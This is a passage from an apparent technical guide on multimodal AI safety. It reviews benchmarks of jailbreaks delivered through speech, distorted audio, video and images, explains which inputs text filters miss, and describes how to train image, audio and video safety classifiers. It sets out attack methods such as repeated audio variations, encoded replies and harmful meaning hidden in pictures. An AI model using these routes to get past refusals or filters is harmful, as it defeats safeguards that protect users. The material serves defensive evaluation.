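Almost all of this speech is synthetic, which would matter if models reacted differently to real people. To check, Peng and colleagues had six volunteers, a man and a woman from each of three demographic groups, record all 246 requests. The average success rate was 21.5 percent for the human recordings and 22.1 percent for the standard synthetic voice. (The baseline is 22.1 because it includes the higher figure for GLM-4-Voice.) Synthetic speech therefore seems good enough for testing carefully read requests, but scripted readings don't reproduce the way people hesitate, mumble and correct themselves when talking to a voice assistant.

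Accents also made little difference to the average rate, which was 22.1 percent with a British accent, 23.8 with an Australian one and 24.5 with an Indian one. But all three raised Spirit LM's rate from 27 percent to about 40, and the British accent halved SALMONN's, from 38.6 to 19.1. Because the effect varies this much between models, a developer should test accents on its own model.

Changing the language had a larger effect. Average success fell to between 6.5 percent in Russian and 18.9 percent in Chinese. Peng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a lack of training data in those languages, which could leave a model unable to understand a request well enough to help with it. But success rose for some models, from 7.3 percent in English to 27.2 percent in Portuguese for Qwen2-Audio, and from 3.3 percent in English to 7.7 percent in Arabic for GPT-4o-Audio. The researchers tested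 the translations only as speech, so the language itself may be responsible, and typed requests in Portuguese might succeed just as often.

### Distorting the sound

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) converted 4,700 questions to speech and made 20 edited versions of each, altering one property at a time (volume, speed, pitch, intonation, background noise, accent or emotion). They tested nine models, using a smaller set of questions for GPT-4o-Audio to save money. They counted an attack as successful if Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, flagged the reply as harmful and the reply was longer than 50 words.

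GPT-4o-Audio answered 0.7 percent of the openly harmful questions in unedited recordings, and no edit raised that rate by more than 1.5 points. Qwen2-Audio answered fewer of them after every edit but one. At the other extreme, background machine noise raised SALMONN-13B's rate from 31.3 to 59.9 percent. The two sizes of SALMONN reacted in opposite ways to the strongest change in intonation, which lowered the rate by 25.0 points on the 7B model and raised it by 11.7 points on the 13B model.

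To look for an explanation, Cheng and colleagues examined the internal representations of three models and found that each audio encoder grouped recordings mainly by type of edit rather than by what the speaker said. In Qwen2-Audio, the grouping followed meaning by the eighth layer of the language model, and by the last layers the representations of edited recordings were close to those of the originals. The edits seem to do little harm when the model removes their effect before responding.

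A single distorted recording does little against the better-defended models, but an attacker can try many. When Cheng and colleagues searched through combinations of edits on a smaller set of questions, the attack success rate rose from 0.7 to 8.4 percent for GPT-4o-Audio and from 13.3 to 48.8 percent for Qwen2-Audio. In JALMBench, 18 edited versions of each request raised GPT-4o-Audio's rate only from 3.3 to 5.7 percent, but 600 random variations raised it to 65.4 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's to 97.6 percent. JALMBench didn't test 600 small variations of the typed requests, so some of that increase may come from the number of attempts rather than from the audio.

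JALMBench classes its most successful attack, which had a 96.2 percent success rate, as audio-based. But in the version the researchers used, another model reworded the request over up to 30 rounds before software read the result aloud, so the figure is strong evidence that persistent rewording works but only weak evidence about the effect of sound.

The choice of measure can also make distortion look more dangerous than it is. Song and colleagues searched for edits to spoken requests that made replies less like refusals while keeping the speech intelligible to people. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. By that measure, distorted recordings succeeded more often than clean ones on all five models compared, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 23.5 to 31.4 percent. But policy violations became less common on all five, falling from 35.0 to 24.9 percent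 on GPT-4o, and the replies became less relevant to the request. Song and colleagues conclude that distortion weakens safety, but it seems at least as likely that the models misheard the request and answered something else.

Sounds other than speech can also carry part of a request's meaning, which tests using only clean speech or added noise don't cover. SACRED-Bench, introduced in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025), combines speech with other audio to test this. A classifier built to catch these attacks by examining the speech, other sounds and text together reduced their success rate to about 20 percent.

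### Video against still frames

Video-SafetyBench (2025) pairs a video with text in each of its 2,264 test items. It covers 48 kinds of risk and includes no jailbreaks, according to a comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Omni-UBench*. Its results showed that a harmful video with a harmless typed instruction can get past a model's refusals.

In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes video weaken refusals. For each of 1,460 requests, they generated four two-second clips showing different related scenes and joined them into one video. They sent the request either as typed text or as writing inside the video. Every request came in a fictional framing designed to get past refusals, so the success rates are much higher than they would be for plain requests. Nearly a quarter of the requests asked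 for legal, financial or health advice, and answering those is much less clearly misuse.

With typed requests, the average success rate across eight open models rose from 56.7 percent with one clip to 64.6 percent with four. The rate rose 18 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and hardly at all on LLaVA-Video-7B. Two commercial models given typed requests rose less than two points between one clip and five, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.4 to 35.9 percent and GPT-5 mini from 23.2 to 24.9 percent. When the request was written inside the video, Gemini's rate rose by seven points and GPT-5 mini's fell by three.

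The researchers also used four open models to compare the four-clip videos with other ways of showing the written request. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Frames sent as images | Frozen writing as video | One clip shown four times | Four different clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5 | 67.5 | 63.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0 | 72.7 | 54.7 | 73.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.7 | 64.9 | 45.3 | 65.3 |
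| LLaVA-Video-7B | 32.8 | 39.5 | 28.4 | 50.7 |

All four models did 15 to 30 points worse with video than with frames from the same video sent as still images. This is fairly good evidence that refusals of images don't fully carry over to video, at least for open models and jailbreak wording.

Kang and colleagues' explanation, that motion and a variety of scenes weaken refusals, is less convincing. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, a video showing only the frozen written request worked almost as well as four different clips. It also succeeded 18 to 20 points more often than a repeated clip, which has more variety than a frozen image. Showing one clip several times worked much less well than showing it once, which variety can't explain either. Something else about how the models process these videos must matter, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

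In another test, the researchers first asked the same model whether one randomly chosen frame was safe, and blocked the video if the model said it wasn't. The average attack success rate across the four models fell from 67.3 to 17.4 percent, so the models could often recognize harm in a single frame even when they failed to refuse the full video. The frames in this test contained the harmful request as written text. Checking one frame would be much less useful when the harm depends on the order of events.

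### One request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models and four versions of Google's Gemini on 972 harmful requests. Each request appeared in 24 forms, including typed text, speech, noisy speech, pictures, video, and combinations of sound and picture with a typed instruction, for a total of 23,328 test items.

To separate safety from misunderstanding, they first asked the model a harmless question about what it saw or heard. Only items that it understood counted toward the results. For each form, they calculated A, the share of understood requests that got a harmful answer, and R, the share that the model explicitly refused. They combined these into a safety score:

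safety score = (1 − A) × (1 + 0.5 × R) ÷ 1.5

A model that refuses everything scores 1, while one that never gives a harmful answer but deflects requests without explicitly refusing scores only 0.67. This seems harsh on models that steer the user toward something harmless.

The consistency score measures how much a model's safety varies between forms. It equals e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the safety scores. If a model scores 0.9 on typed requests and 0.5 on spoken ones, the standard deviation is 0.2 and its consistency is e^(−1), or about 0.37. A model that scores 0.3 on both has a perfect consistency of 1 because it is equally unsafe in both.

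For eight of the 11 models, the table shows the percentage of understood requests that got a harmful answer. The last column is the consistency score.

| Model | One modality | Media with text | Sound and picture with text | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9 | 20.5 | 28.8 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 0.55 |
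| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 0.83 |

Unified-IO 2 has the best consistency of all the models but by far the worst safety, so the two scores are useful only together. An average can still hide a serious weakness. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 5.9 percent of requests in a single modality but 50.8 percent when noisy speech came with a typed instruction.

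Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3 Pro answered more than twice as many of the combined requests as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pan and colleagues report almost the same safety score for the two models on these forms of request, 0.75 and 0.76, but applying their formula to the published rates gives only about 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro. The rates of harmful answers are therefore a better guide than the scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's consistency figure is also doubtful.

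Pan and colleagues conclude that safety deteriorates as inputs combine more modalities. The figures for most models fit that conclusion, but inputs that combine media with text also split the request, with the harmful phrase in the media and a typed instruction that only refers to it, much as in FigStep. This split may cause some of the deterioration.

More detailed results for MiniCPM-o-2.6 suggest that the combination of speech and images isn't always what causes harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 15.6 percent of typed requests, 49.8 percent when the harmful phrase was spoken, and 62.3 percent when it was written in a picture. With both the spoken phrase and the picture, the rate was 61.3 percent, so adding speech to the picture did not raise it.

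Tests on the same model provide some evidence that safety training without audio can reduce harmful answers to spoken prompts. Training on either of two text-only collections reduced these answers from 49.8 percent to 26.8 or 36.5 percent, and training on either of two collections of images and text reduced them to 16.9 percent. The collections also differed in content, so the images may not explain the larger reduction. Converting the training examples into the same form as the test improved the results only slightly. These findings give developers with limited budgets a reason to try existing image and text examples before producing a large set of spoken ones, though they come from one small model.

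### What the tests leave out

The commercial models in JALMBench were a December 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of these audio benchmarks independently tests a full-duplex product such as GPT-Live. They score replies to finished recordings, whereas a person in a live conversation can interrupt, change the subject and come back to a refused request. Peng and colleagues list attacks over several turns as a gap in their work. They noticed that some models agreed to help and then stopped, and a second message might have drawn a full answer from those models.

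The automatic judges vary in quality. In JALMBench, people disagreed with the judge on three of 180 replies. Pan and colleagues used a majority vote of five models, which matched people's verdict on harmfulness 89.6 percent of the time. In the multi-clip study, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, compared with 0.77 between one person and another. Cheng and colleagues' minimum length of 50 words is a particular problem for voice products, because a short spoken answer can still be harmful.

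Several of the collections, including AJailBench, Video-SafetyBench and Omni-SafetyBench, contain only harmful requests. To check for unnecessary refusals, a developer also needs harmless recordings with the same accents, noise and overlapping voices.

The harmful requests in Omni-SafetyBench are also mostly obvious. *MCBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for models that take in pictures, speech and other sounds together, describes them as explicitly harmful. When Omni-SafetyBench combines sound and picture, both repeat the same harmful content, so a model that understands either one has enough information to refuse. Testing for harm that appears only when a harmless sentence is paired with a particular sound or scene requires separate material.

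## Deciding which text filters can be kept

Text filters protect only against content that reaches them in a form they can process. Before deciding which filters to keep, a developer adding images, audio or video to a text model needs to list everything the new model can take in or produce and work out what each safeguard receives.

### A coverage table

A text assistant might gain picture, speech and video input, and the ability to reply with speech or generated pictures as well as text. Existing products come close. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, and text and audio as outputs.

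The developer keeps four safeguards: refusal training, a text input check, a text exchange classifier that checks the request and reply together, and account review based on text logs. It adds software that extracts writing from pictures and video, and software that transcribes speech from both the user and the model.

In the table, "directly" means a safeguard receives the content itself, and "converted" means it receives text made from the content. Refusal training and the input check act mainly on requests, so they have no entries for replies.

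| Content | Refusal training | Input check | Exchange classifier | Account review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | Directly | Directly | Directly | Directly |
| Writing in a picture | Directly | Converted | Converted | Converted |
| The rest of the picture | Directly | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
| Spoken words | Directly | Converted | Converted | Converted |
| Tone and other sounds | Directly | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
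| Writing and speech in a video | Directly | Converted | Converted | Converted |
| Events in a video | Directly | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
| Text reply | – | – | Directly | Directly |
| Words of a spoken reply | – | – | Converted | Converted |
| Sound of the voice in a reply | – | – | Unseen | Unseen |
| Generated picture | – | – | Unseen, except writing | Unseen, except writing |

Each modality should have a separate row for each of its parts, because a single row for images, marked "converted", would hide that the filters receive only the writing in the images.

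The three text safeguards also miss the same content, whereas layers protect a system well when they fail on different requests. A photograph without writing gets past the input check, the exchange classifier and account review because it contains no text for them to check. Only refusal training then takes the photograph into account, and "directly" in that column means only that the photograph reaches the model, which may still fail to refuse.

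### What conversion loses

Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts the writing in a picture as text for the filter to score. It works well against pictures like those in FigStep, where the harmful request is written out in full. But it discards the rest of the picture, including whatever the words refer to. If someone sends a picture of a pig with the caption "Your sister's wedding photo", the filter receives only the caption, which isn't insulting by itself.

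The word-replacement attack that Azulay and colleagues tested exploits this loss, because OCR software would return only the harmless replacement, not the surroundings that reveal the original word.

Captioning covers more of the picture. A separate model writes a description of the image, and the text filter checks that description. The captioning model has to select which details to mention, often without information about which ones matter. "A circuit board with several wires attached" could describe a doorbell or a detonator. Giving the captioning model the user's question should help, but a model that can pick out the dangerous detail could probably classify the picture directly.

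Errors in converting images, audio or video to text add to the filter's own errors. Suppose a text filter catches 80 percent of harmful written requests, and captions preserve the harmful meaning of half the harmful pictures. If the filter also catches 80 percent of those captions, it catches about 40 percent of the harmful pictures.

For speech, the system first detects that the speaker has finished a turn. A speech recognition model then transcribes the recording, and the filter checks the transcript. The transcript can omit tone and background sound, and it can differ from what the main model responds to. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice products, the main model takes in the audio directly while a separate model writes the transcript. OpenAI tells developers to treat the transcript as guidance, not as an exact record of what the model heard. The transcript can also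 arrive after the model has started to reply.

A developer can solve the timing problem by making the model wait for the filter. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a tool that stops a voice model from replying automatically, transcribes each turn and runs a text filter on the transcript. The model replies only if the filter approves the transcript. But the model still responds to the audio, so a transcription error could lead the filter to approve a different request from the one the model answers. Having the voice model write the transcript should reduce such mismatches, though in OpenAI's examples this could cost 3 to 20 times as much, depending on how much of the conversation the model reread.

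Transcripts of spoken replies can be wrong too. In *Bug Report*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer described a shopping assistant built on the voice model gpt-realtime-2. While listing protection plans for devices, the assistant began talking about canceling a subscription and made up an expiry date. The logged transcript stopped mid-sentence, before the change of subject, with no warning of the gap. This happened two or three times in about two weeks of testing. We can't tell from one developer's report how common the fault is, and the missing words were harmless. But if they had been harmful, a filter reading that transcript would have missed them.

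Transcription can also make harmless speech look suspicious. *LiveKit Support for Transcript Normalization Before LLM Calls*, a developer's post on a voice software forum, describes how Microsoft's jailbreak filter blocked callers who spelled out their names. Each name appeared in the transcript as a row of single letters, which probably looked like an attempt to hide a word from the filter.

Text filters may work less well in some languages, even when the transcript is accurate. Microsoft specifically trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others.

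The text filter is still worth keeping on the input side because it checks typed requests directly and catches some harmful requests in OCR text and transcripts with little extra effort. But the developer shouldn't treat filtering converted text as equivalent to filtering typed requests until it has measured how much harmful meaning the conversion preserves.

### The case for a filter on the reply

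The reply is a more promising place to keep a text filter, because a multimodal model may still answer only in text. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Harmful help has to reach the user as text in the reply.
2. The filter reads the whole reply before the user does.
3. A reply that gives harmful help is recognizable as harmful from its text alone.

If all three hold, it doesn't matter whether the user typed the question, spoke it or hid it in a picture.

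Azulay and colleagues tested this idea by running Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B on replies to their encoded picture requests. This text classifier has 0.6 billion parameters, making it much smaller than most of the models whose replies it checked. It flagged most of the replies that their judges had classed as full compliance, and rarely flagged refusals. In a summary for general readers, they write that such a filter catches the "vast majority" of successful attacks and closes most of the gap between pictures and text.

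The test supports keeping a text filter on replies, but the test was easy. It covered only one of the four attacks. That attack asked the model to write out the decoded request before answering, so a compliant reply normally contained the harmful request in plain words as well as the answer. Nobody tried to disguise the reply. The researchers also counted a reply as flagged if the classifier labeled it either "unsafe" or "controversial", which raises recall but would probably block more harmless replies in a real product. They left out replies that partly complied or misunderstood the request. A low rate of flagged refusals also can't show how often the filter would block ordinary conversation.

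The classifier also missed some compliant replies. Azulay and colleagues attribute this partly to its small size, so a larger classifier might do better. They also attribute it partly to mistakes by their judges, who may have classed some harmless replies as compliant.

Other filters may flag refusals more often. OpenAI warns that its moderation model can flag refusals because they discuss harmful content. Blocking a refusal does little damage, but a developer that counts every flagged reply as a successful attack will overestimate how often its model fails.

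### Replies that a text filter misses

Once a model can reply with pictures or sound, harmful help no longer has to arrive as text. OCR and transcription can extract words for a text filter to check, but they don't capture the harm in a fabricated photograph or a cloned voice. For these outputs, the text filter can only supplement a classifier that examines the picture or sound itself.

A model can also cause harm through its actions. A model that uses software tools might follow an instruction in a photograph, send a harmful command and then tell the user only that the task is finished. Even if the command is text, a filter on the final reply never receives it. Microsoft offers a preview version of checks on what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but developers have to switch them on for each risk.

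Whether the filter can read the whole reply before the user sees it depends on the product. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores along with a reply, but the scores arrive only when the reply is complete, so an application that displays text as the model writes it will already have shown the user everything. Microsoft's system checks a streamed reply in segments and stops when it detects content it should block.

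Filters can also fail to run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the application has to check the response for an error message to find out. A developer that relies heavily on the reply filter should decide in advance whether to withhold replies when this happens.

#### Encoded replies

Attackers can ask a model to disguise its reply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a filter can recognize some disguises, such as base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), from the reply alone. Others depend on a code set up in the request, such as harmless names that stand for dangerous chemicals, so the filter needs to see the request too.

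An exchange classifier should handle such codes better because it also reads the request. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the halved rate of serious vulnerabilities is based on only 2 cases in 226,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for Anthropic's earlier system. If the code is in a picture, an exchange classifier that reads only text loses this advantage because it never receives the key.

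Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that broke up the request and obscured the reply, and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and to 32.3 percent with the other. This gives some protection against attackers who need accurate technical help, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

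#### Short replies about a photograph

Suppose a user sends a model a photograph of a partly built weapon and asks, "Is this right?" The model replies, "Yes, that looks right." The reply is harmful only because of the photograph, so even a text exchange classifier that reads the question and reply together has nothing to flag.

A single "yes" conveys very little, but confirmation at every stage could be valuable to someone who lacks the expertise to check their own work. Other harms can result from one short reply. A two-word reply can name a stranger in a photograph, and a reply containing only an address may reveal where someone lives, based on the view behind them. Microsoft lists identifying individuals as a separate risk for models that accept images, and its default filters check for it in the prompt but not in the reply.

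A text filter on replies is most reliable for harms that take many explicit words to deliver, such as detailed instructions or written propaganda. When the user supplies the harmful content as a picture and needs the model only to confirm, identify or choose something, the filter is least reliable, and the developer needs a check that receives both the picture and the text.

A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity while the model is replying, might also supply the missing context. Anthropic's newest system uses one for the first screening of all traffic. The model's internal activity reflects pictures as well as words, so a probe could in principle detect the dangerous photograph even when the text is only a harmless "yes".

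The main text of Cunningham and colleagues' paper describes no tests with pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that most harmful picture requests fell outside the refusal area located with text, which gives some reason to expect that a probe trained on text would miss many such requests. A developer would have to test the probe with pictures before relying on it.

### What providers say their filters cover

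Many developers use filters supplied by the company that makes or hosts the model. The published descriptions often leave out which modalities those filters cover, or address image coverage for only some harms.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither the main text of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues nor *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same system, states whether the classifiers read uploaded images. An earlier Anthropic report describes classifiers that monitor "model inputs and outputs", which leaves unclear whether images are included. A developer therefore shouldn't assume either that the classifiers cover images or that they don't.

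The documented image checks for Claude concern child sexual abuse material. Anthropic matches uploads against known files, and Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a separate Google classifier that screens for such images in requests to the Claude models Google hosts. Neither check would be expected to detect a photograph of a weapon.

#### OpenAI

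OpenAI's free moderation service for developers scores text in 13 categories of harm but images in only six: sexual content, two categories of violence and three of self-harm. The seven text-only categories include hate, harassment, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists audio and video as unsupported.

If a developer sends an image alone, the service returns a score of 0 in each text-only category because it didn't check the image for those harms. Each result includes a field listing which input types each score covers, and the developer's software should read that field before treating a zero as safe. The developer can also run OCR on the image and submit the extracted text, which lets the service score content such as a photographed page of instructions for an illegal act.

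When OpenAI announced image support in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it said it was working to add more image categories. The current documentation, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its code examples, still lists the same six image categories.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes separate "active classifiers" for the Realtime API that can halt a conversation when they detect harmful content. It doesn't state whether these classifiers receive the audio or a transcript, so a developer can't tell from this description whether they would detect harmful sounds other than speech.

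#### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's documentation on live audio is contradictory. Its page on default safety policies lists filters for audio models that cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and replies, and it excludes only the transcription model Whisper. But its overview of guardrails excludes content processed by "audio models such as Whisper", which could mean only transcription models or all audio models. A third page opens with a similar exclusion and then lists GPT-4o's real-time voice model among the audio models, which suggests the broader meaning.

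The pages come from different dates, so the coverage may have changed. Even on the most favorable reading, it is unclear whether the filters examine the sound itself or only a transcript. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's monitoring for repeated abuse covers audio, since Microsoft describes its classifiers as detecting harmful text and images.

For Gemini, Google Cloud lists fixed filters, content filters with adjustable thresholds, a separate security service called Model Armor, and Gemini itself used as a filter. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the fixed filter can reject prompts with prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material. It is unclear from these descriptions which of the filters, if any, examine live audio. The Gemini Live API can transcribe a session, so a developer can at least run their own text filter on the transcript.

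Microsoft recommends testing its filter by sending a prompt that should trigger it and checking for an error code, which shows that the filter blocked the request rather than the model refusing it. A developer can extend this test by sending the same prompt as typed text, as writing in a picture and as speech. If the filter blocks the typed version but not the spoken one, it doesn't reliably cover speech. If it blocks both, it may still be relying on a transcript, so the developer also needs to test harmless words that become harmful only when combined with a sound or picture.

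## Training and checking a classifier for images, audio and video

Text filters can't process photographs that contain no writing or the sound of a voice, so a developer needs a multimodal classifier to check them. The developer first writes a policy and gathers labeled examples, then chooses a base model, trains it, sets the threshold for flagging content, and tests the result.

### Writing the policy

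A policy written for text mostly prohibits requests, such as asking for help with a robbery. A video often isn't a request, so a policy that covers video has to state whether footage of a violent crime breaks the rules by itself or only when the user asks for help committing one.

Different answers to that question probably explain a strange result. Zhu, Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner-Omni, a classifier for text, images, video and audio, and compared it with Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general multimodal model. On UCF-Crime, a collection of crime footage, GuardReasoner-Omni scored about 90 and Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 0. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

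F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 0 means that the model correctly flagged none of the harmful videos. Qwen3-Omni-30B could probably recognize at least some of the crimes, but it was likely applying a rule under which footage of a crime isn't a harmful request, while GuardReasoner-Omni had learned the collection's rule from training examples.

The policy also has to cover combinations of inputs. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "I want to fly" sent with a picture of someone standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they may signal a risk of suicide. Uploads and generated media may also need different rules, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes separate checks for the two.

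Vague rules limit how well a classifier can be trained and checked. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared four of the best classifiers in their benchmark, Omni-UBench, by type of harm. Accuracy averaged 90 percent for clear harms such as illegal activity and fraud, 73 percent for unlicensed professional advice, and 55 percent for a catch-all category of sensitive topics such as politics and ethics. More training examples won't help much with the last category if the people labeling them have no clear rule to apply.

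### Gathering and labeling examples

Research classifiers learn mostly from public datasets. Zhu, Liu and colleagues combined 18 of them into 181,000 examples. Zhu, Wen and colleagues gathered over 210,000 examples for their classifier, OmniGuard, and used software to turn some written requests into speech. Synthetic speech is easy to produce, but it mostly teaches the classifier about words, which a text filter could check in a transcript. An audio classifier also needs recordings whose harm lies in the tone or background sound.

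Harmless examples need as much care as harmful ones. Safety datasets contain mostly harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues added questions from general tests of multimodal models. Still, only 21.9 percent of their samples were harmless, whereas almost everything in a real product is. The most useful harmless examples, such as a medical photograph or an angry shout at a football match, look or sound like violations.

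All versions of a request, whether typed, spoken or drawn, should go together into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the classifier may do well on a spoken test request because it has already learned the typed version.

Wang and colleagues kept a source's own labels where those labels fit their ten categories of harm. For the remaining samples, four language models each chose a category, and the most common choice became the label if enough models agreed. People inspected all the source collections and corrected samples with low agreement.

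The weakness of this method is that the labeling models read text. When a picture or recording came without a written statement of its harmful purpose, another model captioned or transcribed it first. Labels made this way miss the same harms that a text filter misses, and a classifier trained on them would learn to miss those harms too. People should therefore label at least the examples whose harm depends on something a caption or transcript leaves out.

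For some harms, a developer can't gather examples at all. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, even for someone who wants to train a classifier to detect it.

### Three designs

The simplest design needs no training. The developer gives a general multimodal model the policy and the user's content and asks whether the content violates the policy. Wang and colleagues did this with one prompt that listed the ten categories of harm and asked whether the content was safe. A developer can change the policy by editing the prompt, but may have to run a very large model on everything users send.

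Fine-tuning instead trains a smaller model for this one task. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and come in sizes of roughly 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). The base model has to detect the relevant details. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their own classifiers, they left the image and audio encoders unchanged, so training could change how the model classified a picture but not what the encoder extracted from it.

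MultiGuard, which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains only a small classifier on the internal representations of a multimodal model. If those representations come from the model already answering the user, the check adds very little computation. The method relies on harmful content having similar representations in every modality. Developers should test this first, because refusals learned from text often fail to carry over to images.

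### Training

Zhu, Wen and colleagues gave a larger model each training example with its correct label and had it write an explanation of the label. They then trained OmniGuard to produce a verdict, a category of harm and an explanation, minimizing the sum of its errors on the three.

The researchers also trained a version on the labels alone. Adding explanations raised the average F1 score by one to two points in each of the four modalities. The benefit was clearer for combined inputs. On one collection of videos with text and another of audio with text, training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the base model, while training with explanations made it more accurate. However, writing an explanation delays the verdict, which is a serious drawback in a live conversation.

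Another experiment left one modality out of training and tested the classifier on it. Compared with classifiers trained on that modality, F1 fell from 88.1 to 84.7 for text, from 78.3 to 76.8 for images and from 78.9 to 76.6 for video, but rose from 64.6 to 65.1 for audio. A developer may therefore get a usable first classifier before collecting many examples in the new modality. The audio result is weaker evidence for this, because one of the two audio tests consisted of written requests read aloud by software, and the classifier had trained on written requests.

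GuardReasoner-Omni judges the user's prompt and the model's reply together. Zhu, Liu and colleagues first trained the classifier to imitate reasoning written by larger models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the classifier tries each example several times and training favors the attempts that score above average. They kept only examples on which its attempts had given both right and wrong verdicts, because when all the attempts are right or all are wrong, their scores differ too little for the classifier to learn much.

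The score for each attempt was:

reward = F × (A − P)

F is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. A is 0.5 for a correct verdict on the prompt plus 0.5 for a correct verdict on the reply. P is a penalty for long outputs, which applies only when both verdicts are correct:

P = β × tanh((L − T) ÷ T)

L is the length of the output and T is the target length. P is 0 for outputs within the target. The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the output gets longer, so β is the largest possible penalty. If β were 0.2, an output of twice the target length with both verdicts correct would score about 0.85. An output with one wrong verdict scores 0.5 at any length, so shortening the reasoning can raise the score only if both verdicts are still correct.

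The smaller GuardReasoner-Omni did almost as well as the larger one, with an average F1 of 86.2 against 86.4 on prompts. Neither beat the best text-only classifiers on text. Qwen3Guard scored up to 84.3 on written prompts and 78.8 on written replies, while GuardReasoner-Omni scored up to 83.8 and 75.3. A developer adding a multimodal classifier therefore has good reason to keep using its text-only classifier for text.

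### Setting the threshold

Many classifiers give content a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content. OpenAI's general moderation model returns a score for each category and a yes-or-no flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Its users can therefore set their own thresholds. If a classifier writes out its verdict, the developer can often use the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score.

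A developer can choose a threshold by starting from a tolerable false-positive rate. If the limit is one false alarm per 1,000 harmless uploads, the developer scores 100,000 harmless uploads, sets the threshold to flag the 100 highest-scoring ones, and measures recall on harmful examples. Public test sets are too small for setting a threshold this way. Omni-UBench has 2,374 harmless questions about pictures, so a threshold set at one false alarm per 1,000 would depend on about two of them.

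A single threshold for all modalities would be a mistake. In Omni-UBench, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless questions that were text only, 21 percent of those with pictures, 37 percent of those with audio and 47 percent of those with video.

Prompts and replies may need different settings too. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which its strict setting counts as unsafe and its loose setting counts as safe. In the tests by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, the 8B version scored 84.2 on prompts with the loose setting and 76.8 with the strict one. On replies, the strict setting did better, scoring 78.8 against 76.3 for the loose one.

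The measure used to compare settings also matters. Zhu, Wen and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, a classifier built for conversations about pictures, on pictures alone, and it labeled every one safe. Its accuracy was still 64.2 percent because most of the pictures were safe, but its F1 score was 0 because it caught none of the unsafe ones.

### Results on Omni-UBench

Omni-UBench contains 183,977 samples from 37 sources, covering text, images, audio, video and combinations of them. More than half are jailbreaks, which fall into 22 types. All the samples are user requests, so the benchmark tests checks on inputs but not checks on model outputs.

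Wang and colleagues tested seven general models prompted to act as judges and eight dedicated classifiers. The safety score summarizes how well a model detects harmful requests. Utility is the share of ordinary, harmless questions that it lets through. Reliability is 100 minus the model's false-positive rate, in percent, on two diagnostic tests. The balanced score is the geometric mean of these three scores, so a single low score lowers it sharply. For example, scores of 100, 100 and 10 give a balanced score of 46.

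The table covers all 15 models and two more fine-tuned classifiers from the paper's appendix. "Tuned" marks the ones Wang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves.

| Model | Design | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | Prompted | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
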